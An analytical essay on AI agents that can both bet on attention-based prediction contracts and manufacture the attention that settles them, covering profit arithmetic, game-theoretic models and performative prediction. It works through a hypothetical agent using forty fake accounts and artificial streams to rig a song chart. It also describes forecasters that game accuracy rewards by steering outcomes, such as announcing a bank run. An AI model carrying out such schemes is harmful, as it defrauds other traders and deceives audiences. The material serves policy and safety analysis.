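# AI agents that profit from predicting attention and can also create it

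## Being paid to predict attention and able to create it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, trading or buying. Companies now sell agents that trade on forecasts of public events, and agents that write and run errands online for their users. An agent with both abilities could earn money by predicting what will become popular, and could also help make the prediction come true. This is an old conflict of interest, which boxers have when they bet on their own fights. It takes a new form here because popularity consists of plays, clicks and posts, all of which software can produce.

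Suppose an agent holds 10,000 contracts, each of which pays $1 if a certain song tops a streaming chart on Friday. It bought them for 10 cents each, so it has spent $1,000 and will receive either $10,000 or nothing. The same agent runs forty social media accounts that can promote songs. On Wednesday the song is third on the chart. The agent can wait to see whether listeners move it up to first without its help, or it can use all forty accounts to promote it. If the song is first on Friday, the contracts pay the same amount whether or not the agent promoted it.

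### Event contracts and the numbers that settle them

The agent holds an event contract, a tradable bet that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Prediction markets are exchanges for such contracts, and the best known are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues (2026), in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, illustrate the standard form with a contract on whether more than eight inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. The buyer pays 75 cents, and if ten inches fall, the buyer receives $1 and the seller receives nothing. In their second example, the payout is on a sliding scale, set by the share of January days with at least an inch of snow. If there are seven such days out of 31, the buyer receives 23 cents and the seller 77. Someone who can influence the result gains a little from each extra unit on a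 sliding scale, but gains from a yes-or-no contract only by moving the result past the threshold.

The price of a yes-or-no contract is also a forecast. A trader who gives the song a 30% chance expects an average return of 30 cents per contract, so 10 cents looks cheap, and purchases by such traders push the price up. In a March 2026 notice, the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or CFTC (2026), repeated its 2008 view that prices reflect traders' combined beliefs about whether the event will occur. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) is warier and writes that the price "supposedly" implies a probability. That caution is fair, because fees and thin trading distort prices, and the price of the song contract also includes whatever chance traders give to somebody faking the streams.

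Contracts on popularity usually pay according to a published number, called the settlement metric. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, gives two examples from Polymarket. One contract asked which Twitch streamer would be the most watched in July 2026, and its rules named the ranking on a tracking site, TwitchTracker, at noon Eastern Time on 31 July. Another asks which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It settles on the top position of the Arena text leaderboard, where visitors vote between pairs of anonymous answers, at noon on 31 December. Both contracts pay according to what a web page displays at a stated minute, rather than on popularity or quality itself, and the page's owner may not know that the contract exists.

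An attention market is a prediction market whose contracts pay according to views, streams, mentions or a similar measure. The Defiant's *Kaito and Polymarket Unveil 'Attention Markets'* reports that Polymarket and the analytics company Kaito have launched some under that name, with Kaito supplying the technology that measures attention.

The industry around these contracts has grown quickly. Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*. By late September 2026, trading volume had reached $19.46 billion in a single week, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) attributes that doubling mostly to sports, so total volume is a poor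 guide to how much money is bet on view counts.

### Ways to gain from attention

An AI system can gain from predicting attention through a market position, a token or a score. The song contracts are market positions with a fixed payout and a known date.

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Many tokens have no earnings behind them, and their price depends largely on how many people hear about them and want to buy. Publicity can therefore produce a profit without a settlement metric. The holder gains by selling at a higher price, at any hour, if someone will buy before interest fades. Agents can already hold such assets. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* that the payments company MoonPay has released developer tools that let AI agents manage wallets and trade crypto independently.

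Developers train many AI systems with a reward that is a number rather than money. The training procedure pushes the system to increase this number, which may measure forecast accuracy or audience response. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This is performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. It allows a model to score well in two ways, which the paper calls "learning", or fitting the world as it currently is, and "steering", or pushing the world towards a state in which the model's errors are smaller.

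Steering also gets around the standard safeguard for honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster with no influence on the outcome does best by reporting honestly. One common rule charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the reported probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the average penalty works out at

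(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Honest reporting sets p equal to q and removes the first term. The second term measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who can only watch cannot reduce it, but one with forty accounts may be able to. For a song with an even chance of topping the chart, honesty leaves an average penalty of 0.25. If the accounts could make either success or failure certain, the penalty would fall to zero. So a reward for accuracy and a market position create somewhat different incentives. The holder of "yes" contracts wants the song to top the chart, while a forecaster scored on accuracy wants the outcome to be predictable, even if that means making the song fail.

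### Ways to create attention

The most ordinary way to create attention is to make something people want to see or hear, such as a song, a video or a news post, though the audience still decides whether to pay attention. An agent can also amplify existing material by posting, sharing and replying from accounts it controls, which puts it in front of more people and may persuade them that others already like it. Or the agent can inflate the count directly, with scripts that play a song thousands of times with no one listening. Spotify calls these plays artificial streams and, Castle reports, defines them as streams that do not reflect genuine listening intent.

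Record labels routinely make and promote songs, and they profit when those songs succeed. Listeners know this and can discount the advertising. Promotion becomes a problem when it involves concealment. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the usual term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Fans who publicly agree to share a single on release day don't meet this definition because they hide nothing, and neither does one person using a false name, because they aren't coordinating with anyone. The forty accounts in the example meet it if they pose as unconnected music lovers. If each profile named the agent's operator, the accounts would be honest advertising, although the bet behind them would still be secret.

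In practice the methods overlap. A burst of false plays can lift a song onto a chart or into a recommendation list, where real listeners find it. The play count then includes both kinds, and an investigator who looks only at the final count cannot tell how many plays the agent bought.

### Changing the outcome, moving the price, knowing early

When the agent uses its accounts to boost the song, it engages in outcome manipulation, changing the event or the settlement metric so that a bet pays. It could also engage in price manipulation, moving the market price of a contract without changing the event. For example, it might buy contracts in bulk to drive the price from 10 cents to 25, then sell to traders who think the jump reflects news, while the song stays third. The two schemes need different skills, and outcome manipulation shows up in the streaming data while price manipulation shows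 up in the exchange's trading records.

This distinction is less clear for tokens, because a token has no Friday chart and no final payout. A campaign that gets people talking about a token changes the attention its price depends on and the price itself at nearly the same time.

Trading on inside information is different from manipulating an outcome. An employee of the streaming service who sees Friday's chart on Thursday and buys contracts knows the result early but has not changed it. Regulators and exchanges do not always separate the two. Katten's *Know the Outcome Don't Trade CFTC Puts Prediction Markets on Notice* describes two cases that Kalshi investigated as insider trading, in which traders allegedly knew the result in advance, either because they could control it or because they had learned it before publication. Grouping these cases makes some sense to a lawyer, because a person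 who controls an outcome does know something that other traders do not. But it fits the song example badly, because the agent has no confidential data and its only secret is its own plan, which may fail.

### Why attention is easier to move than rain or votes

Stream counts are much less protected from manipulation than weather readings or election results. Anyone can open an account, and one operator can run many accounts and press play repeatedly on each. Posts cannot make it snow in New York, so a trader who wanted to cheat on the weather would have to tamper with the gauge. Persuasion can affect elections, but each voter has one ballot, officials check names against a register, and a trader would usually have to change thousands of minds.

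A CFTC staff advisory, summarised in JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, warns exchanges that contracts may carry a heightened risk of manipulation when they settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decision. This standard can make a music chart with millions of listeners look safer than it is, because the chart counts accounts, and one person or agent may control many of them.

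Timing also helps the manipulator. Castle points out that a ranking at a fixed moment is an easier target than a large annual total, because the manipulator knows the deadline and the size of the gap to close, and can stop once the contract has settled. Genuine listeners may supply most of the streams, leaving only the last few thousand to fake. Platforms also tend to publish figures before investigating them, so the fake activity only has to go undetected until the exchange takes its reading. In June 2026, Kalshi settled a contract on the song "Earrings" before Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams.

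Castle sells bot detection, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its argument rests largely on published market rules and on how public counters ordinarily work, and it concedes that some counts are harder to inflate than others. Reddit said in July 2026 that its systems were revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. Anyone inflating a multiplayer game's player count has to run real copies of the game, which takes computing power, and app stores may require established accounts and payment methods. Forty accounts probably couldn't move a song in 300th place far enough to affect a contract, whatever the platform does. The contracts at risk have a close race, a count that users generate themselves, a precise deadline and enough money at stake to pay for the effort.

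### One agent with both powers

Until recently, running the scheme in the example required one program to trade and another to post. General-purpose assistants now combine the abilities needed for both. OpenAI's Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working when the user is away. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Previously, the cheapest individual plan with access cost $100 a month. Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct compete with them.

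Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that the Dots OpenAI launched in September each work on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and that plugins link them to over 4,000 apps. In OpenAI's demonstrations, one Dot turned interview transcripts into social media posts and another ordered dinner, so the same product can create content and spend money. The first Dot only drafted the posts, but an agent with a browser and a connected account could also publish them.

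OpenAI has put checks on the spending. In the dinner demonstration, the Dot waited for the user's approval before it placed the order. Its unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and users can write rules that require approval or block particular actions. These checks protect users from an agent's mistakes, but they do much less to protect everyone else when the user holds the song contracts, because that user would gladly approve the posts.

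Agents that trade event contracts are also commercially available. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a service from the investing app Public. A customer states a strategy in ordinary language, and the agent converts it into fixed rules. Once the customer approves them, the rules run as code that can buy or sell Kalshi contracts automatically. The agent cannot trade outside the chosen conditions, but this limit does not restrict what the customer's other software publishes about the event.

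X comes closer to combining the power to profit from predicting attention with the power to create it. MoonPay has placed a crypto wallet inside Grok, X's chatbot, so users can buy tokens in the same service where people talk about them. Grigera Naón reports that Grok prepares the transaction and the user confirms it with a passkey. The developer tools MoonPay released earlier in 2026 go further by letting an agent manage the wallet by itself.

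These reports describe the parts of an agent that could bet on an outcome and then promote it, most of which are in consumer products. None describes an agent that did both. Someone could build the agent from the example by connecting a trading account and a set of social media accounts to one assistant, unless the assistant's maker, the exchange or the social network blocked the combination.

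## When it pays to bring about the outcome one has bet on

The agent in the song example profits from using its forty accounts only if it holds enough contracts, and the promotion raises the song's chances enough, to cover the promotion's cost. The same is true of a human trader with a promotion budget, and economists and computer scientists developed most of the theory with human traders in mind. Their models also cover the harder cases, in which other traders expect the scheme or run their own.

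### The profit condition

A trader buys n contracts at a price of p dollars each, and each pays $1 if the song tops the chart. The trader then chooses a push of size a, which might be a number of fake streams or paid posts. The push costs c(a) dollars and gives the song a winning probability of q(a). Expected profit is

n(q(a) − p) − c(a).

A winning contract pays $1, so q(a) is also the average payout per contract in dollars, and q(a) − p is the average gain per contract. The average profit on the whole position is that gain times n, minus c(a), the cost of the push.

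The most profitable push satisfies

n·q′(a) = c′(a),

where the prime mark means the rate of change as the push grows. The left side is what a slightly larger push adds to the value of the position, and the right side is what it adds to the bill. With 50,000 contracts, each extra percentage point of winning probability is worth $500, so the trader should keep buying streams for as long as the next point costs less than that. With 5,000 contracts the limit is $50. The streams cost the same in both cases, which is why large positions are so much more dangerous than small ones.

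The purchase price p does not appear in the second equation because the trader has already spent that money by the time of the push. The price affects the decision to buy, but a trader who overpaid for the contracts has just as much reason to push as one who bought them cheaply.

With a yes-or-no contract, the benefit of a push rises unevenly. If the song is 40,000 streams behind the leader, the first 10,000 fake streams do almost nothing, and any beyond a safe margin are wasted. So a trader who finds a push that satisfies the equation still has to compare it with not pushing, and a partial push is often the worst choice.

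### A worked example

Suppose the song has a 3% chance of topping the chart and the contracts cost 3 cents, so that buying them without promoting the song earns nothing on average. A $5,000 push would raise the chance to 60%. (These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

The push adds 57 cents to the average value of each contract, so it pays for itself at about 8,800 contracts, which cost roughly $263. With 50,000 contracts, the trader spends $1,500 on the bet and $5,000 on the push. The trader then has a 60% chance of finishing $43,500 ahead and a 40% chance of finishing $6,500 behind, for an average profit of $23,500.

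Most of that profit depends on how well the push works. Raising a song's chance from 3% to 60% multiplies its odds by almost 50, which is plausible only in a close race. If the same $5,000 raised it to only 13%, the trader with 50,000 contracts would break even.

### When other traders expect the push

The example also assumes that nobody else suspects a push. If other traders think there is a 50% chance of one, they will value the contract at 31.5 cents, the average of 3 and 60 cents. A trader who buys 50,000 contracts at that price and then pushes gains about $9,250, having staked $15,750 rather than $1,500. At any price above 50 cents, the scheme loses money.

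If others suspect a push, a trader who knows that none is coming can also profit by betting against the song. Each contract costs 68.5 cents and has a 97% chance of paying $1. On 50,000 contracts the average profit is $14,250, which is more than pushing would earn, and there is no promotion to pay for. Traders who worked this out would expect a push less than half the time, and the price of a bet on the song would fall. The two strategies become equally profitable when others expect a push about 41% of the time. A bet on the song then costs 26.5 cents, and the trader earns about $11,750 on average either way. This can last only if the others can't tell which side the trader has taken and somebody keeps accepting the losing side of the trades.

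### Filling the order and keeping the count

Few markets would have 50,000 contracts on offer at 3 cents. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price of the next purchase, an effect called price impact. If every 1,000 contracts raise the price by one cent, the last of the 50,000 costs 53 cents. The average price is then 28 cents, which reduces expected profit from $23,500 to $11,000.

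There is a simple upper limit on what price impact leaves. Let λ be the price rise caused by each contract bought. The trader stops buying when the price reaches the true chance after the push, q, and by then has gained on average half the gap between q and the starting price p. The most the position can earn before the cost of the push is therefore

(q − p)² / (2λ).

If the price moves one cent for every 1,000 contracts bought, this is about $16,200. In a thin market, where the price moves one cent for every 100 contracts, this is only about $1,600, so the $5,000 push loses money however well it works.

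Market depth, the amount traders can buy without moving the price much, thus has opposite effects on manipulating the price and manipulating the outcome. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models price manipulation, and predicts that later trades will partly undo it and that markets with more traders should be harder to move. But a deep market helps someone who intends to change the outcome, because they can buy a large position without drawing much attention.

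The platform may also correct the count. If there is a chance r that it removes the fake streams in time and the song falls back to its original 3%, the push is worth only (1 − r) times as much. A one-in-four chance of correction reduces the $23,500 profit to $16,375. The chance would have to exceed 82% to eliminate the profit, or about 65% if other traders already expect a push half the time and also price in the correction. Only corrections made before settlement affect the profit, and Spotify's correction to "Earrings" came too late.

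Punishment can cost a trader more than they put in. A 10% chance of losing $235,000 in fines, frozen balances and closed accounts would cancel the $23,500 gain, even if the fake streams stayed on the chart. A trader with nothing on deposit and disposable accounts has much less to lose.

### Traders who push in opposite directions

In the cases so far, only one trader could influence the outcome. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) lets every trader do so. The motivating example is a company whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and can also help or delay the project. Each trader starts with a personal belief about the project, receives some private evidence, and chooses both a bet and how much to help or delay. The cost rises disproportionately with the amount of help or delay, and helping costs the same as delaying.

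The model measures a push by its effect on the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For each trader,

log odds of success = initial log odds + everyone's evidence + (m₁ + m₂ + …),

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the traders' pushes, positive for help and negative for hindrance. A push of 0.5 raises an even chance to 62% but a 3% chance to just under 5%. In this model, then, long shots are poor targets, and the song example works only because its push is very strong.

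Traders who bet on success help the project, and those who bet against it hinder it. Their efforts partly cancel, and the money they spend cancelling each other is wasted. With two equally cautious traders, the efforts cancel completely only when the price is 50 cents. Below that, the optimist makes more effort, because the optimist's own estimate is closer to 50%, where the same effort changes the probability most. Above 50 cents, the pessimist makes more effort. The net effect moves the project's probability of success towards 50%, but never past it.

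A market can anticipate manipulation perfectly and still have a lot of it. In this model, the price already includes the effect of all the pushing, so nobody profits by surprise. Traders push anyway because each takes the price as given and wants the bet to win. The same reasoning removed p from the earlier equation.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Every trader knows that the others can manipulate the outcome, and every trader ignores the effect of their own trades on the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen concede is "perhaps unrealistic". They also assume that a trader's appetite for risk does not change with wealth. Without that assumption, they expect the price to be a biased estimate of the probability. They cite a 1989 model by Vila in which traders cannot observe whether a manipulator is present. That is closer to a market on song streams, where a hidden operator can still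 profit because other traders don't expect the manipulation.

### Traders who decide the result between them

Some contracts settle on what a group of people decide, and members of the group may hold the contracts. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) reduces this to a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private hint of 0 or 1, has a chance to trade, and then votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average vote in dollars, so it is worth $1 if both vote 1, 50 cents if they split, and nothing if both vote 0.

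Alice trades first. She knows the probability that Bob won't trade, in which case he votes honestly according to his hint. Both trade with an automated market maker, a program that starts the price at 50 cents and pays each trader for improving the forecast. In one version of the rule, the payment is the amount by which the trader's change to the price reduces its squared error.

Suppose Alice raises the price. Whatever Bob does, she now earns more from a high result, so she will vote 1, and Bob can tell this from her trade. If he trades too, he effectively chooses the result, because the contract will be worth $1 if he votes 1 and 50 cents if he votes 0. He can forecast either value perfectly. If Alice left the price at x, voting 1 earns him (1 − x)² and voting 0 earns him (x − 0.5)². These are equal at 75 cents, and above that price he does better by voting 0, which reduces what Alice earns.

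So Alice stops at 75 cents, which leaves Bob just enough profit to make agreement worthwhile. He raises the price to $1, they both vote 1, and they take the largest possible payment from the market maker, with three-quarters going to Alice. They have colluded without communicating, and the result may have nothing to do with Bob's hint. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, the fuller version of this work by Chakraborty and Das, finds a more even split of about 68% to 32% under a logarithmic payment rule, so the choice of rule affects how the profit is divided.

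The game has two kinds of equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In the collusive kind just described, Alice's price depends only on which way she thinks Bob's hint probably points. In the informative kind, Bob will probably stay away and vote honestly, so Alice has to estimate his vote. Her price is then her true expectation of the result, and if the two hints are related, an observer can work out her hint from the price. She may still vote against her own hint, because she tends to vote the way she expects Bob to.

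Chakraborty and Das call the collusive cases "high participation", but the threshold is low. In one example with the squared-error rule, the players collude once Bob has about a 5% chance of trading. In two examples with the logarithmic rule, the thresholds are 4% and 17%. A small chance that the other decision-maker also holds a bet is enough to make the price an unreliable source of information.

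When Bob does trade, the final price exactly equals the result in both kinds of equilibrium. A market's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the traders did not influence the outcome, since they may be forecasting their own votes.

The model can also include more than two voters, as real contests do. If the additional voters are honest and never trade, there are still two kinds of equilibrium, but Bob's actions now depend on his own hint, so even the collusive kind reveals some information. Outsiders who trade before Alice only change her starting price. Chakraborty and Das expect incentives to be weak where each person has little influence, but an operator with thousands of accounts has the influence of a large bloc of voters and only one set of bets to protect.

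### Pushing a settlement price

An older literature deals with contracts that settle on a market price. *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1990) analyses futures, agreements that set a price now for a later date. Under cash settlement, the loser pays the winner the difference between the agreed price and the spot price (the price for immediate purchase) on the settlement day, and nobody delivers any goods.

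*Cross-product Manipulation in Electricity Markets, Microstructure Models and Asymmetric Information* (Lo Prete, Hogan and colleagues, 2019) restates the model before adapting it to electricity. The model has an informed trader who knows something about the asset's real value, a manipulator who has no such information, and "noise traders" who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The manipulator takes a futures position on the first date and trades in the spot market on the second. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value. The manipulator's order moves the price because the market maker can't distinguish it from the informed trader's.

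The manipulator loses money on the spot trade on average, because the trade itself pushes up the purchase price, but gains more on the futures. The scheme is profitable as long as the futures position is larger than the spot trade. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) quotes Kumar and Seppi, who call this "punching the settlement price". The scheme depends on cash settlement, which pays out the entire position at the distorted price. The holder of 50,000 song contracts receives $1 for each without selling anything, whereas a speculator who has talked up a token has to sell it, which pushes the price back down.

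The manipulator must also bet on a rise or a fall at random, with equal probability, or other traders would learn to anticipate the push. Lo Prete and colleagues found no sign of such randomness in the positions of Louis Dreyfus Energy Services, which was accused of manipulating an American electricity market. They concluded that some other theory would be needed to explain how the alleged scheme could have kept working. Competition also limits profits, which Kumar and Seppi show fall towards zero as the number of manipulators grows.

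Manipulators of streams have an advantage over manipulators of market prices, because being expected does not weaken their effect. A market maker who suspects a late order can discount it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) includes this in a model of Bitcoin contracts, where an attempt to manipulate the price moves it less the more often traders expect such attempts. A play counter adds one for every play that gets past the platform's filters, however many people saw the campaign coming.

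An Indian case from September 2012 shows how much it helps to control several accounts. In the last ten minutes before a set of stock futures expired, the share price rose from 69 to 88 rupees, and it lost almost all of that gain the next day. The regulator alleged that connected entities holding 76% of the outstanding futures caused the rise. According to Agarwalla and colleagues, the buying was at 14.5 rupees above the undisturbed price but raised the settlement price by only 7, because settlement used a half-hour average. On those figures, the losses on the shares would have been about twice the gain on the futures. The scheme made sense only because the entities were allegedly buying mostly from each other, so one account's loss was another's gain. In the profit condition, the extra accounts greatly reduced c(a). The regulator's investigation was still open when the paper appeared.

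### Paid for the price itself

Some people profit from a high price on a prediction market regardless of the event's outcome. A record label, for example, might want news reports to describe its song as the favourite. Trading to raise the price for such a reason is price manipulation, and Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, ask how much information the market still provides when it occurs.

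In their model Alice trades first and Bob second, each with a private signal, and neither can affect the event. Alice also receives a payment from outside the market that grows with the final price. Bob therefore has reason to distrust her if she raises it. What rescues the market is that exaggeration costs her less when her news really is good. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who believes f and reports r expects to lose

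b[f log(f/r) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − r))],

where b sets the size of the payments.

Suppose b is $1,000 and Alice puts the probability at 50% after good news and 30% after bad. Convincing Bob that the news is good is worth $100 to her. If the news is bad, reporting 50% would cost her about $82, so she would do it, and Bob cannot trust a report of 50%. Reporting slightly above 52% would cost her more than $100 if the news is bad, so she would not do it, but less than a dollar if the news is good. She can therefore prove that her news is good by overstating it a little, and Bob, who understands this, corrects the price. Chen and colleagues compare this to job applicants getting a costly degree to show employers that they are able.

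This works only when Bob knows about the outside payment. If he knows only that Alice might have one, an honest Alice with good news reports 50%, a paid Alice with bad news copies her, and Bob cannot tell them apart. Chen and colleagues prove that information is always lost in this case if the payment is large enough. Even when Bob knows about the payment, the model has other equilibria in which Alice hides her signal, and in some cases no report is extreme enough to convince him. Still, the result is a reason to make traders disclose their interests. An AI agent that trades under an anonymous account, for an owner whose other holdings nobody knows, closely matches the case in which Bob is unsure about the payment.

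### What cheap AI content changes

Fake engagement was cheap before AI agents could manage a campaign. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a late 2025 experiment in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement. It got more than 100,000 units for about 252 euros, or a quarter of a cent each, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the usual price of verifying an account by text message at under 30 US cents, so the forty accounts in the song example could be verified for $12. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found higher prices in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

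Raw counts are already this cheap, so AI probably makes the most difference to the expensive part of a push, which is writing posts that real people believe and answering their replies. This lowers and flattens c(a), since the thousandth plausible post costs little more than the first. If the $5,000 push cost $500, the break-even position would fall from 8,800 contracts to about 880, a bet of $26.

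Thin markets also become profitable when a push costs less. In the market where buying just 100 contracts moved the price by a cent, a position could earn at most about $1,600. That is too little to justify a $5,000 push, but it leaves about $1,100 after a $500 one. Few people would spend a week working for that amount. An agent that can read settlement rules, find close races and write the posts could attempt many such markets at once, and an operator with hundreds of small positions would be harder to notice than one with a single large position. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and none of these models has been tested on AI agents.

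Cheaper content does not increase market depth, so the $1,600 ceiling stays the same even if the push is free. An exchange can lower the ceiling by limiting the size of positions.

It also doesn't make the accounts harder to trace to one another, though better writing may help them pass as human. Platforms differ widely in how many fake accounts they remove. Four weeks after the NATO purchases, X had removed 82% of them, Facebook 39% and Instagram 22%, according to PPC Land. VKontakte, a Russian network, had removed 96% but left the engagement from the deleted accounts visible. Even X's figure is little help in estimating how many accounts would be removed before a contract that settles within days.

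Rivals can buy the same tools at the same price. Holders of "no" contracts can promote a competing song, or report the fake accounts to the platform, which may cost them nothing. If their efforts cut the song's chance from 60% back to 30%, the original trader's expected profit on 50,000 contracts bought at 3 cents drops from $23,500 to $8,500. At 13%, the expected profit is zero, though both sides have paid for their campaigns and the chart includes many plays that nobody listened to.

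## How a forecast can make itself come true

In the schemes so far, the trader had to pay to promote something. A published forecast can sometimes influence the outcome without any promotion. Suppose a well-known forecasting service runs no accounts and buys no streams, but announces that a song has a 70% chance of topping the chart. Playlist editors may then add the song, and fans who had given up may start playing it again. If the song's chance was 50% before the announcement, it may now be higher.

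### Bank runs and election forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) explains, he meant a false belief that prompts new behaviour, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". His example was an imaginary bank that is sound until depositors hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, it does fail.

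Forecasters want to be right, but a forecast that was correct when they wrote it may become wrong once people read it and react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down a quiet country road, which then fills with traffic.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that people's reactions to forecasts make economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the answer that came in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast of prices can, in principle, still be correct after people have reacted to it. Herbert Simon showed the same that year for elections, where a forecast may move voters toward the leader or toward the underdog.

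A square graph can show the argument. The bottom edge measures the forecast, from 0% on the left to 100% on the right. The left edge measures the event's actual chance once people have reacted to the forecast, from 0% at the bottom to 100% at the top. The forecast equals the actual chance along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

Now draw a curve that shows the reaction to every possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, which puts it on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0%. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no chance is above 100%. A pencil that travels from one edge to the other without leaving the paper must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate even after its own influence on the outcome. If φ(r) is the event's actual chance after the forecaster reports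 r, a fixed point satisfies

φ(r) = r.

The same argument covers forecasts that make themselves less likely to come true. If a more confident forecast always lowers the song's chance, perhaps because it alarms a rival's fans, the curve slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal exactly once.

The proof requires continuity, which means that a small change in the forecast changes its effect only slightly, but real reactions can change abruptly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances of graduating fall below a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 60%, and a student has a 70% chance of graduating with help and 50% without. No single forecast is correct, because any forecast below 60% brings help and makes the chance 70%, while any forecast of 60% or more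 brings no help and leaves the chance at 50%.

### Several forecasts that are all correct

A curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose people react weakly to forecasts near 0% or 100%, where the race looks settled, and strongly to forecasts near the middle. The curve is then S-shaped. One example is

φ(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.5)(r − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% each make one of the brackets zero, so all three are fixed points. A forecaster who announces 10% will be right, because the song will then top the chart about one time in ten. A forecaster who announces 90% under the same conditions will also be right.

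These fixed points respond differently to a small error in the forecast. A service might forecast the success rate of many similar songs, check how often they succeed, and publish the observed rate as its next forecast. If its first forecast is 60%, about 62% of the songs succeed. When it publishes 62%, about 65% succeed. After ten rounds the forecast has reached 88% and is still moving towards 90%. A forecast that starts at 40% drifts down towards 10% in the same way.

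The fixed points at 10% and 90% are therefore stable, and 50% is a tipping point. A fixed point is stable if the curve's slope there is between −1 and 1, because each round then shrinks the error. The slope is 0.52 at the two outer points, so an error of one percentage point falls to about half a point in one round. At 50% the slope is 1.24, so the error grows.

The curve can cross the diagonal more than once, giving several correct forecasts, only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere. In that range, raising the forecast by one point raises the actual chance by more than one point. Few forecasts of songs are likely to have that much influence.

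Bank runs are a more plausible case, because each depositor has good reason to worry about what the others will do. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. The equation has the same form as the one above, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. After a forecast of 50%, the actual chance of a run is just under 48%, and after a forecast of 70%, it is almost 72%. A newspaper that revises its forecasts will drift away from the tipping point at 60%, toward either 10% or 90%.

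When several forecasts would each prove correct if announced, the forecaster can choose the profitable one. In the song example, someone might buy 50,000 contracts at 10 cents and then announce a 90% chance. The contracts cost $5,000 and are now worth $45,000 on average. Announcing the forecast costs nothing, so c(a) in the earlier profit condition is zero. Anyone who checked the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong, since songs rated at 90% would succeed about 90% of the time.

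### Why pay for accuracy encourages exaggeration

The squared penalty also affects which fixed point a forecaster prefers. An honest forecast at a fixed point r incurs an average penalty of r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore prefer fixed points far from 50% and would not care whether the song succeeded or failed.

This indifference is more troubling in the case of the bank. The newspaper's AI has the same average penalty, 0.09, whether it announces 10% and the bank probably survives or announces 90% and the bank probably fails. If the upper fixed point were 95%, its penalty there would be less than 0.05, and it would do better by predicting the run. Other proper scoring rules do not solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, every strictly proper rule makes either the highest or the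 lowest fixed point the best one. ("Strictly" means that, without influence, no other report does as well as the honest one.)

The forecaster can often do better still with a report that is not a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses a simple case in which the event's chance moves part of the way towards the forecast:

φ(r) = αr + (1 − α)p.

Here p is the chance without any influence, and α is the weight of the forecast, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete control. If p is 60% and α is 0.4, the only fixed point is 60%, and a forecaster who reports it receives an average penalty of 0.24.

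For any other report r, the average penalty is (r − φ)² + φ(1 − φ), by the earlier formula. In this example φ is 0.4r + 0.36, and substituting that gives

0.2r² − 0.32r + 0.36.

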